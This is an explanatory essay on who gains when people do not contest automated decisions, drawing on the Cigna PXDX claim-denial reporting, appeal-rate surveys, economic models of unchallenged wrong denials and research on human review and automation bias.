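# Who gains when people do not challenge automated decisions, and do rights to human review protect them?

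## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision, charge or offer that software makes, or that a person makes by mostly following the software's output. Insurers settle claims this way, online platforms remove posts, lenders reject applicants and government agencies send debt notices. To contest an automated decision is to ask the decision-maker, or an outside body, to change it, and an appeal is the formal way to do so. The process usually starts only when somebody asks. Many guidelines on artificial intelligence mention the ability to contest decisions, but Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, notes that they offer little guidance on what the process should look like.

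### One denied claim

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna kept a list, known internally as PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

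Cigna Healthcare (2023) disputes this account, describing PXDX as simple code-matching software that uses no artificial intelligence and runs only after the patient has been treated. It says the resulting denials make up less than 1% of its claims, and that doctors and laboratories in its network should not bill patients for them. Whether the software counts as AI hardly matters here, because a decision is still automated when a person signs what a matching program flags. The billing point matters more, because some patients who never objected may have owed nothing. The loss would then have fallen on whoever did the test.

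*Your insurer's AI denied your claim in 1.2 seconds* (Komando, 2026), a consumer guide, says patients have 180 days to appeal after a denial letter. If van Terheyden had not appealed, the denial would have stood. Cigna estimated in one corporate document that 5% of people would appeal. He did, but in April 2022 a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, as his plan allowed. In late June, seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

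A passive user is a person who lets an automated decision or offer stand, for whatever reason, such as someone who had put the first letter in a drawer. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people contest. The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that end wholly or partly in the person's favour.

### What contesting asks of a person

Contesting a decision differs from what researchers call recourse, which is what a rejected applicant seeks when they want to know what to change before applying again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse concerns a future decision, while contesting concerns a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that someone seeking recourse assumes the decision was right and tries to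 change so that they get a better one, while someone contesting it thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

Cigna's April letter gave a reason that was useless as advice for next time but rather good material for an appeal. The missing condition was an earlier documented deficiency, and only a test could have produced that document, so the reasoning was circular.

Most people won't get a letter like that. According to Huang and Grote, the person affected by a decision has to detect the error, while the model's developers and users have to show that it is reliable overall. An explanation of the decision may not be enough to find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the standard techniques for explaining a model's output can reveal that it goes wrong somewhere near a person's case, which is weak ground for reversing the decision in that case. They argue that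 better grounds include a false entry in the person's data, a neglected fact that would overturn the result, or a set of equally well-supported models that disagree about the person. Van Terheyden had a neglected fact, the blood result. Seven teachers in Houston who lost their contracts over scores from a performance-measuring algorithm had much less to work with, because the company behind the algorithm treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. According to Pursuit, the teachers and their union argued successfully that they could not meaningfully challenge a score whose basis they could not see.

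People can contest a decision together and outside official channels. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual graded British school leavers by algorithm and gave them no process for appealing. Students protested, and teachers' own assessments replaced the algorithm's grades. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes, including this one, and defined contesting as making an explicit demand of an identifiable organisation. By that definition, a jobseeker who fills a CV with keywords to get past a filter is resisting the software but not contesting it. The organisations in these disputes often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the ways to complain, or offered small concessions and waited. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, which show that a clear demand can fail but not how often ordinary complaints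 meet the same treatment.

### Three kinds of silence

People can stay silent at three different points, and an appeal helps at only one of them.

- **Not negotiating an offer:** a driver renews car insurance at the price a program quotes, without asking for a lower one.
- **Not checking an output:** a worker accepts the pay that scheduling software has calculated, without comparing the hours with her own record.
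- **Not challenging a decision:** a patient who believes that a denial is wrong pays the $350 anyway.

The driver has nothing to appeal because she accepted the insurer's offer, probably under a standard-form contract, which one side writes and offers to everyone without negotiation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) places much of the power of automated systems at this early stage, before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score. Even a successful appeal is later decided using those categories.

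The worker may have a strong right to complain, but she doesn't know of anything to complain about. Reminding her of that right won't help much, because she needs to see the hours the software used. The patient, by contrast, already suspects the error but doesn't challenge it because of the effort, the delay, or doubt that it will do any good.

It is hard for an organisation to tell why someone did not contest a decision. An insurer has the same record, a denial with no appeal, whether the patient never read the letter, read it and gave up, or thought the insurer was right. The lack of an appeal therefore doesn't show whether the patient agreed with the decision or felt wronged by it.

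### Two powers called "override"

The word "override" is confusing because it is used for two powers that belong to different people. An override right is the affected person's legal or contractual right to have an automated decision reviewed and replaced. The reviewer has the other power, which is to replace the software's result with a different one. Van Terheyden had an override right, and three doctors in turn could have replaced the denial he received, but the first two let it stand.

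Aghion and Tirole (1997) described a similar gap inside firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and a boss can lose it to subordinates while keeping formal authority, for instance when the boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The analogy is loose, since a code-matching program has no interests of its own as a subordinate does, but the point about overload carries over well. A doctor who works 160 hours in a month and does nothing except deny 60,000 claims has under ten seconds for each, so the list effectively determines the outcome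 even though she has the formal authority.

Human review therefore needs a strict definition. It is the examination of an automated decision by a person with the power to change it, either before it takes effect or after a complaint. If the former employees are right, the Cigna doctors who signed denials in bulk had that power but did not examine the claims. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to elaborate. The second doctor did cite the records, but still upheld the denial. That alone doesn't prove the review was a formality, because a reviewer who upholds a decision may simply agree with it. But agreement can also come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

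Before the right to contest a decision can change the result, the person has to know the right exists and use it in time, and the reviewer has to open the case, find something in it beyond the software's own output, and be willing to depart from that output. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the person's part requires clear eligibility, easy filing, plain-language notice of rights, defined timelines and support for those affected. The reviewer's part is harder to write into a rule. When the Australian government consulted on an AI ethics framework in 2019, most of the responses analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) called for the same process as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. Pursuit raises the concern that a team of people could not keep up with the volume. On large platforms, according to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), existing review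 panels work without published standards, so users have little to hold them to.

Automatic escalation is a rule that sends a decision to independent review without a request from the affected person. It would have sent van Terheyden's claim to the outside doctor without his having to press for it, but it would not by itself have made that doctor review the claim carefully.

### Exploitation without a villain

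To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). On the usual view, the exploiter gains and the other person ends up worse off than if they had been treated fairly. In ordinary speech the word also suggests intent, but philosophers disagree about whether exploitation requires it. *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* (Steiner, 2017) argues that exploitation is a form of injustice and so need not be intentional. Benjamin Ferguson, whose position the encyclopedia sets out, holds that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that the gains wrong the other person. He worries that unfair transactions are everywhere, often with neither side knowing who got the better deal, and that it would be absurd to blame people for all of them.

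Steiner's view is more useful for automated decisions, because an insurer can gain from wrong denials without anyone deciding to cheat. A list goes into the software, some of the denials are wrong, few people object, and the insurer saves money. Exploitation here therefore means gaining from decisions or terms that would not survive if the people affected contested them, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition leaves the question of blame open. Ferguson's condition may well still apply, since an organisation that keeps losing appeals ought to wonder about the denials that nobody appealed.

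Here, "would not survive" means would not survive review by someone competent and fair. Actual appeals are only a rough guide to which decisions those are, because a company may pay a bad claim when arguing costs more than the bill, and a hurried reviewer may uphold a bad denial.

Honest error is different, and some of it is unavoidable. In the setup Freiesleben and colleagues describe, a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay (y = 1) or not (y = 0), but cannot observe this when deciding. It uses the recorded facts x to estimate the probability of repayment, p(x), and approves the loan when p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 0.8, the lender refuses all ten of a group of applicants whose true probability is 0.7, although about seven would have repaid. Those seven refusals are wrong about the applicants but correct under the lender's rule. Other errors occur when the model's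 estimate of p(x) is wrong or the recorded facts are false.

Whether a mistake is exploitative depends on who gains from it. The lender loses the interest on seven good loans, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the $350. Because the definition leaves out intent, even one such mistake strictly counts as exploitation. The charge is stronger against a practice in which most errors favour the organisation and it keeps what most of the people affected never claim back.

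Some denials are correct. PXDX covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, including chemical peels, that Cigna pays for only with specific diagnoses. A patient whose plan excludes a chemical peel has no reason to appeal. One bad case also doesn't show how common such cases are. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, published on the trade site ICD10monitor, argues that the vitamin D story does not prove malfeasance, though its writer has little doubt that every insurer denies claims it should pay.

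The reversal rate on appeal is not the error rate of all decisions, because contested decisions differ from uncontested ones (the selection problem). Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 25 win. Half of the appeals succeed, which is roughly the rate that *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports for appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials among the 1,000 could be anything from 2.5%, if none of the 950 patients who did not appeal had a valid claim, to 97.5%, if all of them did.

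The hardest case to distinguish from exploitation is a cheap, rough first decision that a later step is supposed to correct. Such decisions are fine in principle. For example, a bank blocks an odd-looking card payment, texts the customer, and releases the money when she replies. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the bills in question, so some shortcut makes sense. But this defence depends on the correction happening. The bank's customer only has to answer one text, whereas Van Terheyden needed two rounds of review over a $350 test even though he is a physician, and Cigna had planned on 19 out of 20 patients not challenging their denials. If a rough decision is final for nearly everyone who receives it, it has to be judged as a final decision.

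That leaves two questions. Do organisations gain enough when people do not challenge decisions to affect how they decide and what terms they offer? And does a formal right to contest a decision, or to have a person review it, change that when most people who have the right never use it?

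## How can an organisation profit when few people object?

An insurer's average gain from wrongly refusing a claim depends on how many people appeal, how often they win, and what an appeal costs the insurer. A small model shows the exact relationship. The model is invented for illustration, not taken from a published paper, and its dollar figures don't describe any actual insurer.

### The gain from one wrong denial

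Suppose an insurer refuses valid claims worth v dollars each. A fraction a of the claimants appeal, and each appeal succeeds with probability r. Each appeal costs the insurer h dollars to handle, whatever the outcome. If an appeal succeeds, the insurer pays the claim plus a penalty p, such as a fine or interest.

Compared with paying straight away, the insurer starts out v dollars ahead. With probability a it then faces an appeal, which costs it h for certain and a further v + p with probability r. Its average gain from a wrong denial is therefore:

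gain = v − a[r(v + p) + h]

If a successful appeal only restores what the insurer owed, and we ignore handling costs, then p and h are zero and the gain is v(1 − ar). The insurer therefore profits from wrong denials unless everyone appeals and wins, in which case it breaks even. If everyone appealed and nine in ten won, it would still keep $100 of every $1,000 it wrongly refused.

Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal if it denied their claims for low-cost tests. At that rate, an insurer that denies valid $350 claims keeps at least $332 per claim on average, before penalties and handling costs. If each appeal cost $300 to handle, that would reduce the average by only $15.

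Suppose the insurer loses nine appeals in ten (r = 0.9) and, each time it loses, must pay the $1,000 claim (v) plus a $1,000 penalty (p). With handling costs of $100 per appeal (h), an appeal costs the insurer $1,900 on average. If half of its customers appeal 60% of the time and half appeal 2% of the time, 31% of wrong denials are appealed. The insurer still gains $1,000 − 0.31 × $1,900 = $411 on the average wrong denial. The gain disappears only when about 53% of wrong denials are appealed.

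### Why people don't appeal, and what a firm can do about it

For the person, an appeal is worth making if qv is greater than c, where q is her estimate of the chance of success and c is the burden of appealing in time, fees and worry. Her estimate may be far from the true chance, r. A patient who thinks she has a one in ten chance of recovering $1,000 won't put in more than $100 worth of effort, even if nine in ten such appeals succeed.

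*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies almost the same rule to people deciding whether to go to court without a lawyer. The main cost in its model is drafting. If drafting costs $300 and the chance of winning is one half, only claims above $600 are worth bringing. An AI tool that halves the drafting cost lowers the threshold to $300. People do seem to be bringing more cases. In fiscal 2025, 16.8% of non-prisoner US federal civil cases had a self-represented party, while for nearly two decades before that the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. Relative to prisoner petitions in the same districts, the rise was 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. The timing is consistent with AI causing the rise, but doesn't rule out other causes.

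Two other recent papers fit the rule. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment on assigning school places, participants appealed in 82% of the rounds in which they could under a method whose mistakes an appeal could often correct, and in 67% under another method. Stakes also matter. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of property-tax assessment by algorithm, found that both appeals and the reductions owners won from them rose steeply with the value of the property. The appeals did not undo the algorithm's gains in fairness, however, so an uneven appeals process need not cancel out a better first decision.

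An organisation can reduce appeals by raising c or lowering q. In the example, each percentage point it takes off the appeal rate is worth $19 per wrong denial. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) modelled a familiar way of raising c. The first person to take a call can offer only a limited payout, and the customer has to go through more hassle to reach a manager who can offer more. Dukes and Zhu found that a firm can make more profit this way. On q, Arbel and Shapira (2019), in *Consumer Activism*, point to evidence that customers who read their contract after something has gone wrong may become less likely to complain, because some contracts contain unenforceable terms that put them off.

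Dukes and Zhu also say hassle can serve a respectable purpose by screening out illegitimate claims. The rule shows when that could work. Suppose an honest claimant puts her chance at 90% and a dishonest one puts his at 20%. On a $1,000 claim, any cost of complaining between $200 and $900 stops him but not her. On a $100 claim, the same costs stop both of them. Hassle is therefore a poor filter when claims are small or honest people underrate their chances. This reasoning doesn't show how often firms set up their complaints departments with any of this in mind. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, Dukes and Zhu drew on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries themselves.

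### Do the people who object protect everyone else?

Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argued in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* that careful customers can protect careless ones. They reasoned that a firm selling to the mass market usually can't afford to find out which customers have compared prices and terms, or to write a separate contract for each group. If enough people shop around, the firm has to compete for them, and everybody else gets the same terms. They were less sure how many people are enough. During the debate over a US law on disclosing the cost of credit, Senator Douglas said that 10% of customers could police the market, and a national commission wanted between a third and a half to know the interest rates, but neither justified the figure.

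Appeals can protect people in the same way. Suppose the insurer in the example can't tell which customers are likely to appeal, so it must treat them all alike. If the penalty rises from $1,000 to about $2,470, wrong denials are no longer profitable, and the half who almost never appeal are as safe as the half who usually do.

The original version of the argument relies on people reading contracts, and Arbel and Shapira think too few do for it to work. They rely more on people who complain afterwards, and call the most determined "nudniks", a Yiddish word meaning, roughly, busybodies. A nudnik demands to speak to the manager, posts the bad review and might sue over a torn $40 pair of pants, even when the effort outweighs what she could win. Nudniks are rare. In a 2006 survey of shoppers, only 6% of those who had a problem told the firm about it, and Arbel and Shapira report that the share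 who take action rarely exceeds 10%, even for more expensive goods. But one nudnik can do a firm a lot of damage, so a firm that doesn't know which customers are nudniks has a reason to treat everyone decently.

Both versions depend on that condition. Schwartz and Wilde say in a footnote that the argument assumes firms do not discriminate between customers by knowledge or sophistication. This was a fairly safe assumption about a department store in 1979.

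### What prediction changes

Now suppose the insurer can tell in advance which half a customer belongs to. Denying a valid claim from the vocal half costs it $140 on average ($1,000 − 0.6 × $1,900 = −$140), so it pays those claims promptly. Denying one from the quiet half gains it $962 on average ($1,000 − 0.02 × $1,900). For 1,000 valid claims, split equally between the groups, the two policies compare as follows.

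| | Deny everyone | Deny only the quiet half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 500 |
| Gain per wrong denial | $411 | $962 |
| Gain averaged over all 1,000 claims | $411 | $481 |
| Appeals | 310 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 279 | 9 |
| Penalty that would remove the gain | about $2,470 | about $54,400 |

Predicting who will object raises the insurer's profit only modestly, from $411 to $481, but it greatly raises the fine needed to protect people. When the insurer can't predict who will object, a fine of two and a half times the claim protects everybody. Once it can, protecting the half least likely to object takes a fine of about 54 times the claim, because the insurer pays the fine on fewer than 2% of its wrong denials.

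The vocal half would also have nothing to complain about, since they would find the insurer quick and fair, and would say so if asked.

In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could use past claims data to pick out people who won't appeal. Her concern isn't evidence that they do this. In a related case, Bar-Gill (2019) reports in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* that critics faulted the car insurer Allstate for setting prices partly by how likely each customer was to compare offers.

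Bar-Gill's main point is that such algorithms can pick up customers' mistaken beliefs about a product as well as its real value to them. Suppose two people would each go to the gym once a month, but one of them believes he'll go every week and would pay more for a membership. A seller with enough data can charge him more because of his mistake. When a seller with market power charges customers exactly what the product is worth to them, they gain nothing from buying it, but when it charges for a mistaken belief, they end up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The half of the insurer's customers who don't object are in a similar position if they stay silent because they underestimate their chances of success.

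Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* that personalisation often helps people by matching them with products that suit them, but can seriously harm those who lack information or misjudge what they are buying. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) keep that view in *Algorithmic Harm*, a reply to critics, and also discuss the disadvantages of banning personalisation. Whether a prediction helps or harms people depends largely on what the firm does with it. An insurer that knew who was unlikely to appeal could just as well check those people's denials again before sending them.

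### Who ends up with the money

The insurer has kept its gain so far, but in a competitive market it may have to pass some or all of it on to customers through lower prices. Customers who don't object can then end up partly subsidising those who do.

The standard account is *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006). A hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and other extras, which cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are like this, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, and the hotel breaks even. A rival could advertise a $100 room with free extras and warn people about the other hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can take the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a cell phone. If the inconvenience is worth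 $10, the total is $90, which is still less than the rival's price. The rival therefore educates people who then stay with its competitor. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it explains why no hotel warns guests about the charges even when advertising is free.

Their general result is that, under perfect competition, firms can keep hiding the charge if the share of unaware customers is greater than e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the extra and p̄ is the highest price the firm can charge for it. In the hotel case that is $10/$20, or one half. If 60% of guests are unaware, the room sells for $100 − 0.6 × $20 = $88. Unaware guests pay $108. Aware guests pay $88 and bear $10 of inconvenience, for a total of $98, which is still less than the $100 they would pay at the honest hotel. If only 40% are unaware, the room sells for $92 and the aware guest's total rises to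 $102, so the honest hotel can attract her.

Appeals can produce the same transfer. Suppose each customer has one valid $1,000 claim, the insurer denies only the quiet half, and competition makes it return the whole gain in lower premiums. Everyone's premium falls by $481. The vocal half get their claims paid, so they are $481 better off than they would be with an honest insurer. The quiet half lose nearly all of their $1,000 and end up about $500 worse off. The insurer makes no extra profit, but it can't easily stop, because paying every valid claim would mean charging $481 more than its rivals. The vocal customers would leave, and the quiet ones might well leave too, because they would see the higher premium but not the better treatment.

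Competition doesn't always return the money, though. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) studies markets in which the visible price can't fall below some floor. A bank whose accounts are already free, for example, could pay people to open one, but a big enough payment would attract people who take the money and never use the account. Because the firm can't lower the visible price any further, it keeps what it earns from hidden charges. In *Exploitative Innovation* (2016), the same economists found that firms that can't return all of their hidden-price profits often have stronger incentives to invent new hidden charges than to improve the product.

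Private knowledge about customers can also keep prices up. *Dynamic competition in deceptive markets* (Johnen, 2020) models firms that learn from usage data which of their own customers are naive. This weakens competition even when all the firms sell the same product, because a rival that cuts its price can't tell whether it will attract the profitable customers or the ones who avoid every fee. Similarly, an insurer with years of claims records might be able to predict which customers won't appeal and keep much of the resulting profit.

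Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested the cross-subsidy in a simulated car-rental market, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers rented out cars below cost and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and a pre-ticked add-on that renters had to cancel by a deadline. Half of the renters then got an assistant that could cancel the add-on. These renters saved $13.70 a day when the sellers' behaviour was frozen. Once the sellers could adapt, they raised their daily rates and took back about a third of that. An earlier forecast, which used simple fixed rules in place of the language models, had put the cost to renters without assistants at $3.60 a day. But in the simulation, sellers cut their fees or dropped them for everyone, so the cost was about $0.40 a day, with a margin of error that included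 zero.

This result favours people who don't object, but it depends on two unusual conditions. The sellers never knew which renters had an assistant, so they could not charge fees only to those without one. The simulated renters also read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas tracking of real shoppers finds that at most 1% open a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao also found that in other versions of the market, unassisted renters could end up worse or better off, depending on how much the sellers earned from fees when the assistants arrived.

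### What might hold a firm back

The model leaves out several things that could make wrong denials unprofitable.

The risk of losing repeat customers is one obvious limit on this profit. A restaurant that pads its bills loses its regulars. The insurer gains $962 from wrongly denying a quiet customer, so if her future business is worth $2,000 in profit, denials stop being profitable once they drive away about 48% of such customers. That many are unlikely to leave, because quiet customers are the least likely to act and some never notice the mistake. Patients whose employer chose the insurer can't easily leave either. People do learn with time. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer extra fees the longer they have had their accounts, but also expect new customers to keep arriving, old ones to forget, and firms to come up with new charges.

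Reputation could restrain firms more, because it reaches people who haven't had a claim yet. MSI's *Customer Frustration by Design?*, a summary of the Dukes and Zhu model, warns that deliberate frustration can damage a firm's name and eventually its profits. Arbel and Shapira are more doubtful about online reviews, because few customers write them and those who do aren't typical. A firm that treats likely complainers well can also have excellent reviews while treating other customers badly.

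Regulators can look for wrong denials without waiting for anyone to appeal, which would considerably change the profit calculation. A regulator who relies on appeals is in a weaker position. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns automated removal of posts, notes that the selection problem makes appeals a poor estimate of the number of errors, but that successful appeals do set a minimum. In the insurance example, that minimum drops from 279 to 9 when the insurer starts to target the quiet half. The regulator sees a 97% improvement, although the true number of wrong denials has only halved.

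AI might also make appeals so easy that nearly everyone files one. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) predicts that government offices will receive more requests for this reason. It cites the precedent of claims-management companies, which file templated claims in bulk for things like delayed flights and keep a cut. If such help raised the appeal rate of the quiet half from 2% to 30%, the insurer's gain on each of them would fall from $962 to $430, so wrong denials would still be profitable.

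The pattern of denials is the best evidence against a profit motive. League, Shepard and Wagner (2026), in *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, studied private health insurance claims in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2020. Insurers refused roughly 13 to 15% of billed items, mostly cheap and routine ones, and there was little sign that they singled out sicker patients. Many refusals were predictable, as 28% were for a procedure that the same insurer refused more than 80% of the time. League and colleagues attribute much of this to doctors dealing with many insurers whose rules differ. When patients switched insurers, denials rose by about 5 percentage points, largely because the doctor's office had sent the bill to the old insurer.

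This counts against the idea that insurers use denials to avoid expensive patients, but it is weaker evidence against the model. Appeals are least worth anyone's time when the service is cheap, so a firm that profited from unchallenged denials would show the same pattern. The doctor's office would usually be the one that didn't appeal, since League and colleagues think patients bear relatively little of the cost. An error caused by confusion over billing codes also saves the insurer money if nobody challenges it.

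The remaining defence is that quick, rough decisions save money. Suppose software flags 100 claims for denial, of which 20 are valid and worth $1,000 each, and a person could check all 100 for $50 each, or $5,000 in total. Appeals at the 31% rate would recover $5,580 of the $20,000 at stake, so the check would get patients another $14,420. If the check cost $300 per claim, or $30,000 in total, the rough decision would be sensible, provided people had a cheap way to correct it. At $50 the check is worth doing, but the insurer would have to pay $5,000 for it and give up the $8,220 it gains from the 20 mistakes. It has a financial reason to pay for the check only if at least about two-thirds of the people it wrongly refuses would appeal.

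## Why do people accept what a machine decides or offers?

Many people who let a decision stand never agreed with it. Some didn't know they could object, and others found it too much trouble or thought nobody would listen. An appeal is worth making when qv is greater than c. Trouble raises c, the burden of appealing, and thinking nobody would listen lowers q, the person's estimate of her chances. Someone who doesn't know she can object doesn't make this calculation at all.

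### Not knowing that a right exists

When a US insurer refuses to cover care, the patient may be able to take the case to a government agency or an independent medical expert, as van Terheyden did. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 3,605 insured adults in 2023. Only 34% of those with private insurance knew of this right, compared with 45% of people on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 58% of people on Medicare, which mostly covers people over 65. Three-quarters of all respondents didn't know which government agency to call for help. The Department of Labor regulates private employers' health plans, but none of the privately insured people who thought they knew whom to call named it.

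People don't seem to learn much about their appeal rights from being refused. In the same survey, 69% of those whose insurer had not paid for care they thought was covered did not know whether they had appeal rights (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*). Insurers must explain those rights when they deny a claim, so many of these people had presumably received an explanation that they didn't read or didn't take in.

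The Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, asked people directly why they had not appealed. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reports the answers of working-age adults in 2023. Among those who had let a refusal of recommended care stand, 45% weren't sure they had the right to appeal and 40% weren't sure whom to contact. (People could tick several reasons.)

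The Commonwealth Fund ran its survey again in 2025. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* covers 4,589 privately insured adults and eight focus groups, and about half of the people with a denial had appealed. Among those who didn't appeal, 34% were unsure whether they had the right to when the insurer had refused approval in advance, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. The figure was 56% when the insurer had refused to pay afterwards, according to the trade news site Fierce Healthcare. This may be because the later refusal reaches patients as a bill, and they assume they owe it.

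These answers may overstate how much ignorance matters. People who don't intend to appeal have little reason to find out whether they can, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that they weren't sure they were allowed to appeal than to admit they couldn't face it.

People who don't know the formal procedure often try to resolve the problem in other ways. Pollitz and colleagues found that 84% of people with a denied claim took some step over their biggest insurance problem (which was not always the denied claim), such as phoning the insurer or asking a doctor or relative for help, while only 15% filed a formal appeal. A patient who phones to ask the insurer to pay, hears that the plan doesn't cover the test and hangs up has contested the decision without leaving an appeal on record. Treating everyone who didn't appeal as passive therefore includes some people who tried and gave up. Appeal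 rates also depend heavily on the survey question. Gupta's figure is 43%, partly because it includes appeals by the doctor's office.

### Effort and delay

When a private insurer reversed a denial, the patient saved $136 on average, according to a study reported in OR Manager (2025), a trade magazine for surgical departments. If an appeal has an even chance of success, its expected value is $68. If it also takes three hours on the phone, the patient earns less than $23 an hour for unpleasant work, so many people would sensibly decide not to appeal.

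Long waits make appealing harder. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, nearly 80% of people who had received an answer to an appeal over advance approval had waited at least two weeks. For appeals over bills, more than 60% had waited at least a month. Some people in the focus groups said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime. Oscar, a man in his thirties whose insurer would not pay for lab tests, paid the bill because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Sally challenged her insurer's refusal to pay for an ultrasound it had told her it would cover, but staff sent her from one person to another and her voicemails went unanswered for two or three days at a time.

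Doctors' offices also give up on denied claims, even though they have billing staff who know the rules and send claims all day. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, cite an estimate that appealing costs a provider roughly half of the revenue at stake, and note that many denied claims are never appealed as a result. This is better evidence that effort matters than anything patients report about themselves, because providers know exactly what they are giving up.

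### Expecting no answer

AJMC lists three reasons people gave for not appealing a refusal of advance approval in 2025. The most common, at 43%, was doubt that an appeal would make any difference. One focus-group member, John, whose insurer had stopped paying for physical therapy after a shoulder operation, suspected that the company refused everyone at first to see who would fight. His suspicion is not evidence that the company does this, but a patient who shares it may well conclude that the system is rigged and not appeal.

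This pessimism may be excessive. The Commonwealth Fund found that 30% of people who appealed such refusals got the care their doctor had recommended, and another quarter got approval for something different. People who didn't appeal might have succeeded less often, though, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

On social media, low expectations of an appeal seem more realistic. CEDMO's *We Have European Rules, but No Protection* reports a survey of 1,524 people in the Czech Republic in early 2026, run for a Central European research network on digital media. Over the previous year, 8% had had a post removed. Half of them appealed, but only 14% of those appeals succeeded, and in 27% of cases the outcome was unclear. These percentages rest on about 60 appeals, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%, and even a 25% chance would put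 off most busy people.

People also struggle to judge their chances of a successful challenge when they don't know what they did wrong. *Are you aware of your rights online?*, from Finland's communications agency Traficom, reports an online survey of 3,000 adults in late 2025. Of the people whose content or account a platform had acted against, 44% received a notice with reasons, 38% received a notice without reasons, and 16% heard nothing. Only 28% of the full sample said they knew their rights in such cases.

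Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 reports that users had sent to a campaign website between 2015 and 2017. In 108 of them, the user wasn't sure which post had caused the trouble. One Australian who ran a Facebook page offered to delete the offending post if Facebook would identify it, but the company never did and refused to restore the page. People who write to a campaign are angrier than most, so the share is a poor guide to users in general. But if even they couldn't find out what they had done, less determined users had no better chance.

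Offering a way to appeal may not change how people feel about an automated decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing against a moderation decision with no appeal at all. None of the designs made people think the decision was fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, the inconsistency of the rules and the use of automation. The experiment measured opinions rather than outcomes, so a good appeals process might still correct errors without winning people's confidence.

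Users seem to want a person to respond to them. *AppealMod* (2023) cites earlier research in which social media users compared appealing to "speaking into a void" because no human ever engaged with them. The AppealMod system is meant to reduce moderators' workload by making users do more work before a human moderator deals with their appeal. Its designers hoped that users who completed this work would get more attention. The extra work may be worthwhile for those users, but it doesn't help someone who already thinks that nobody is listening.

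### Taking the machine's word for it

Sometimes people don't object because they assume the software is right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on automation bias. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

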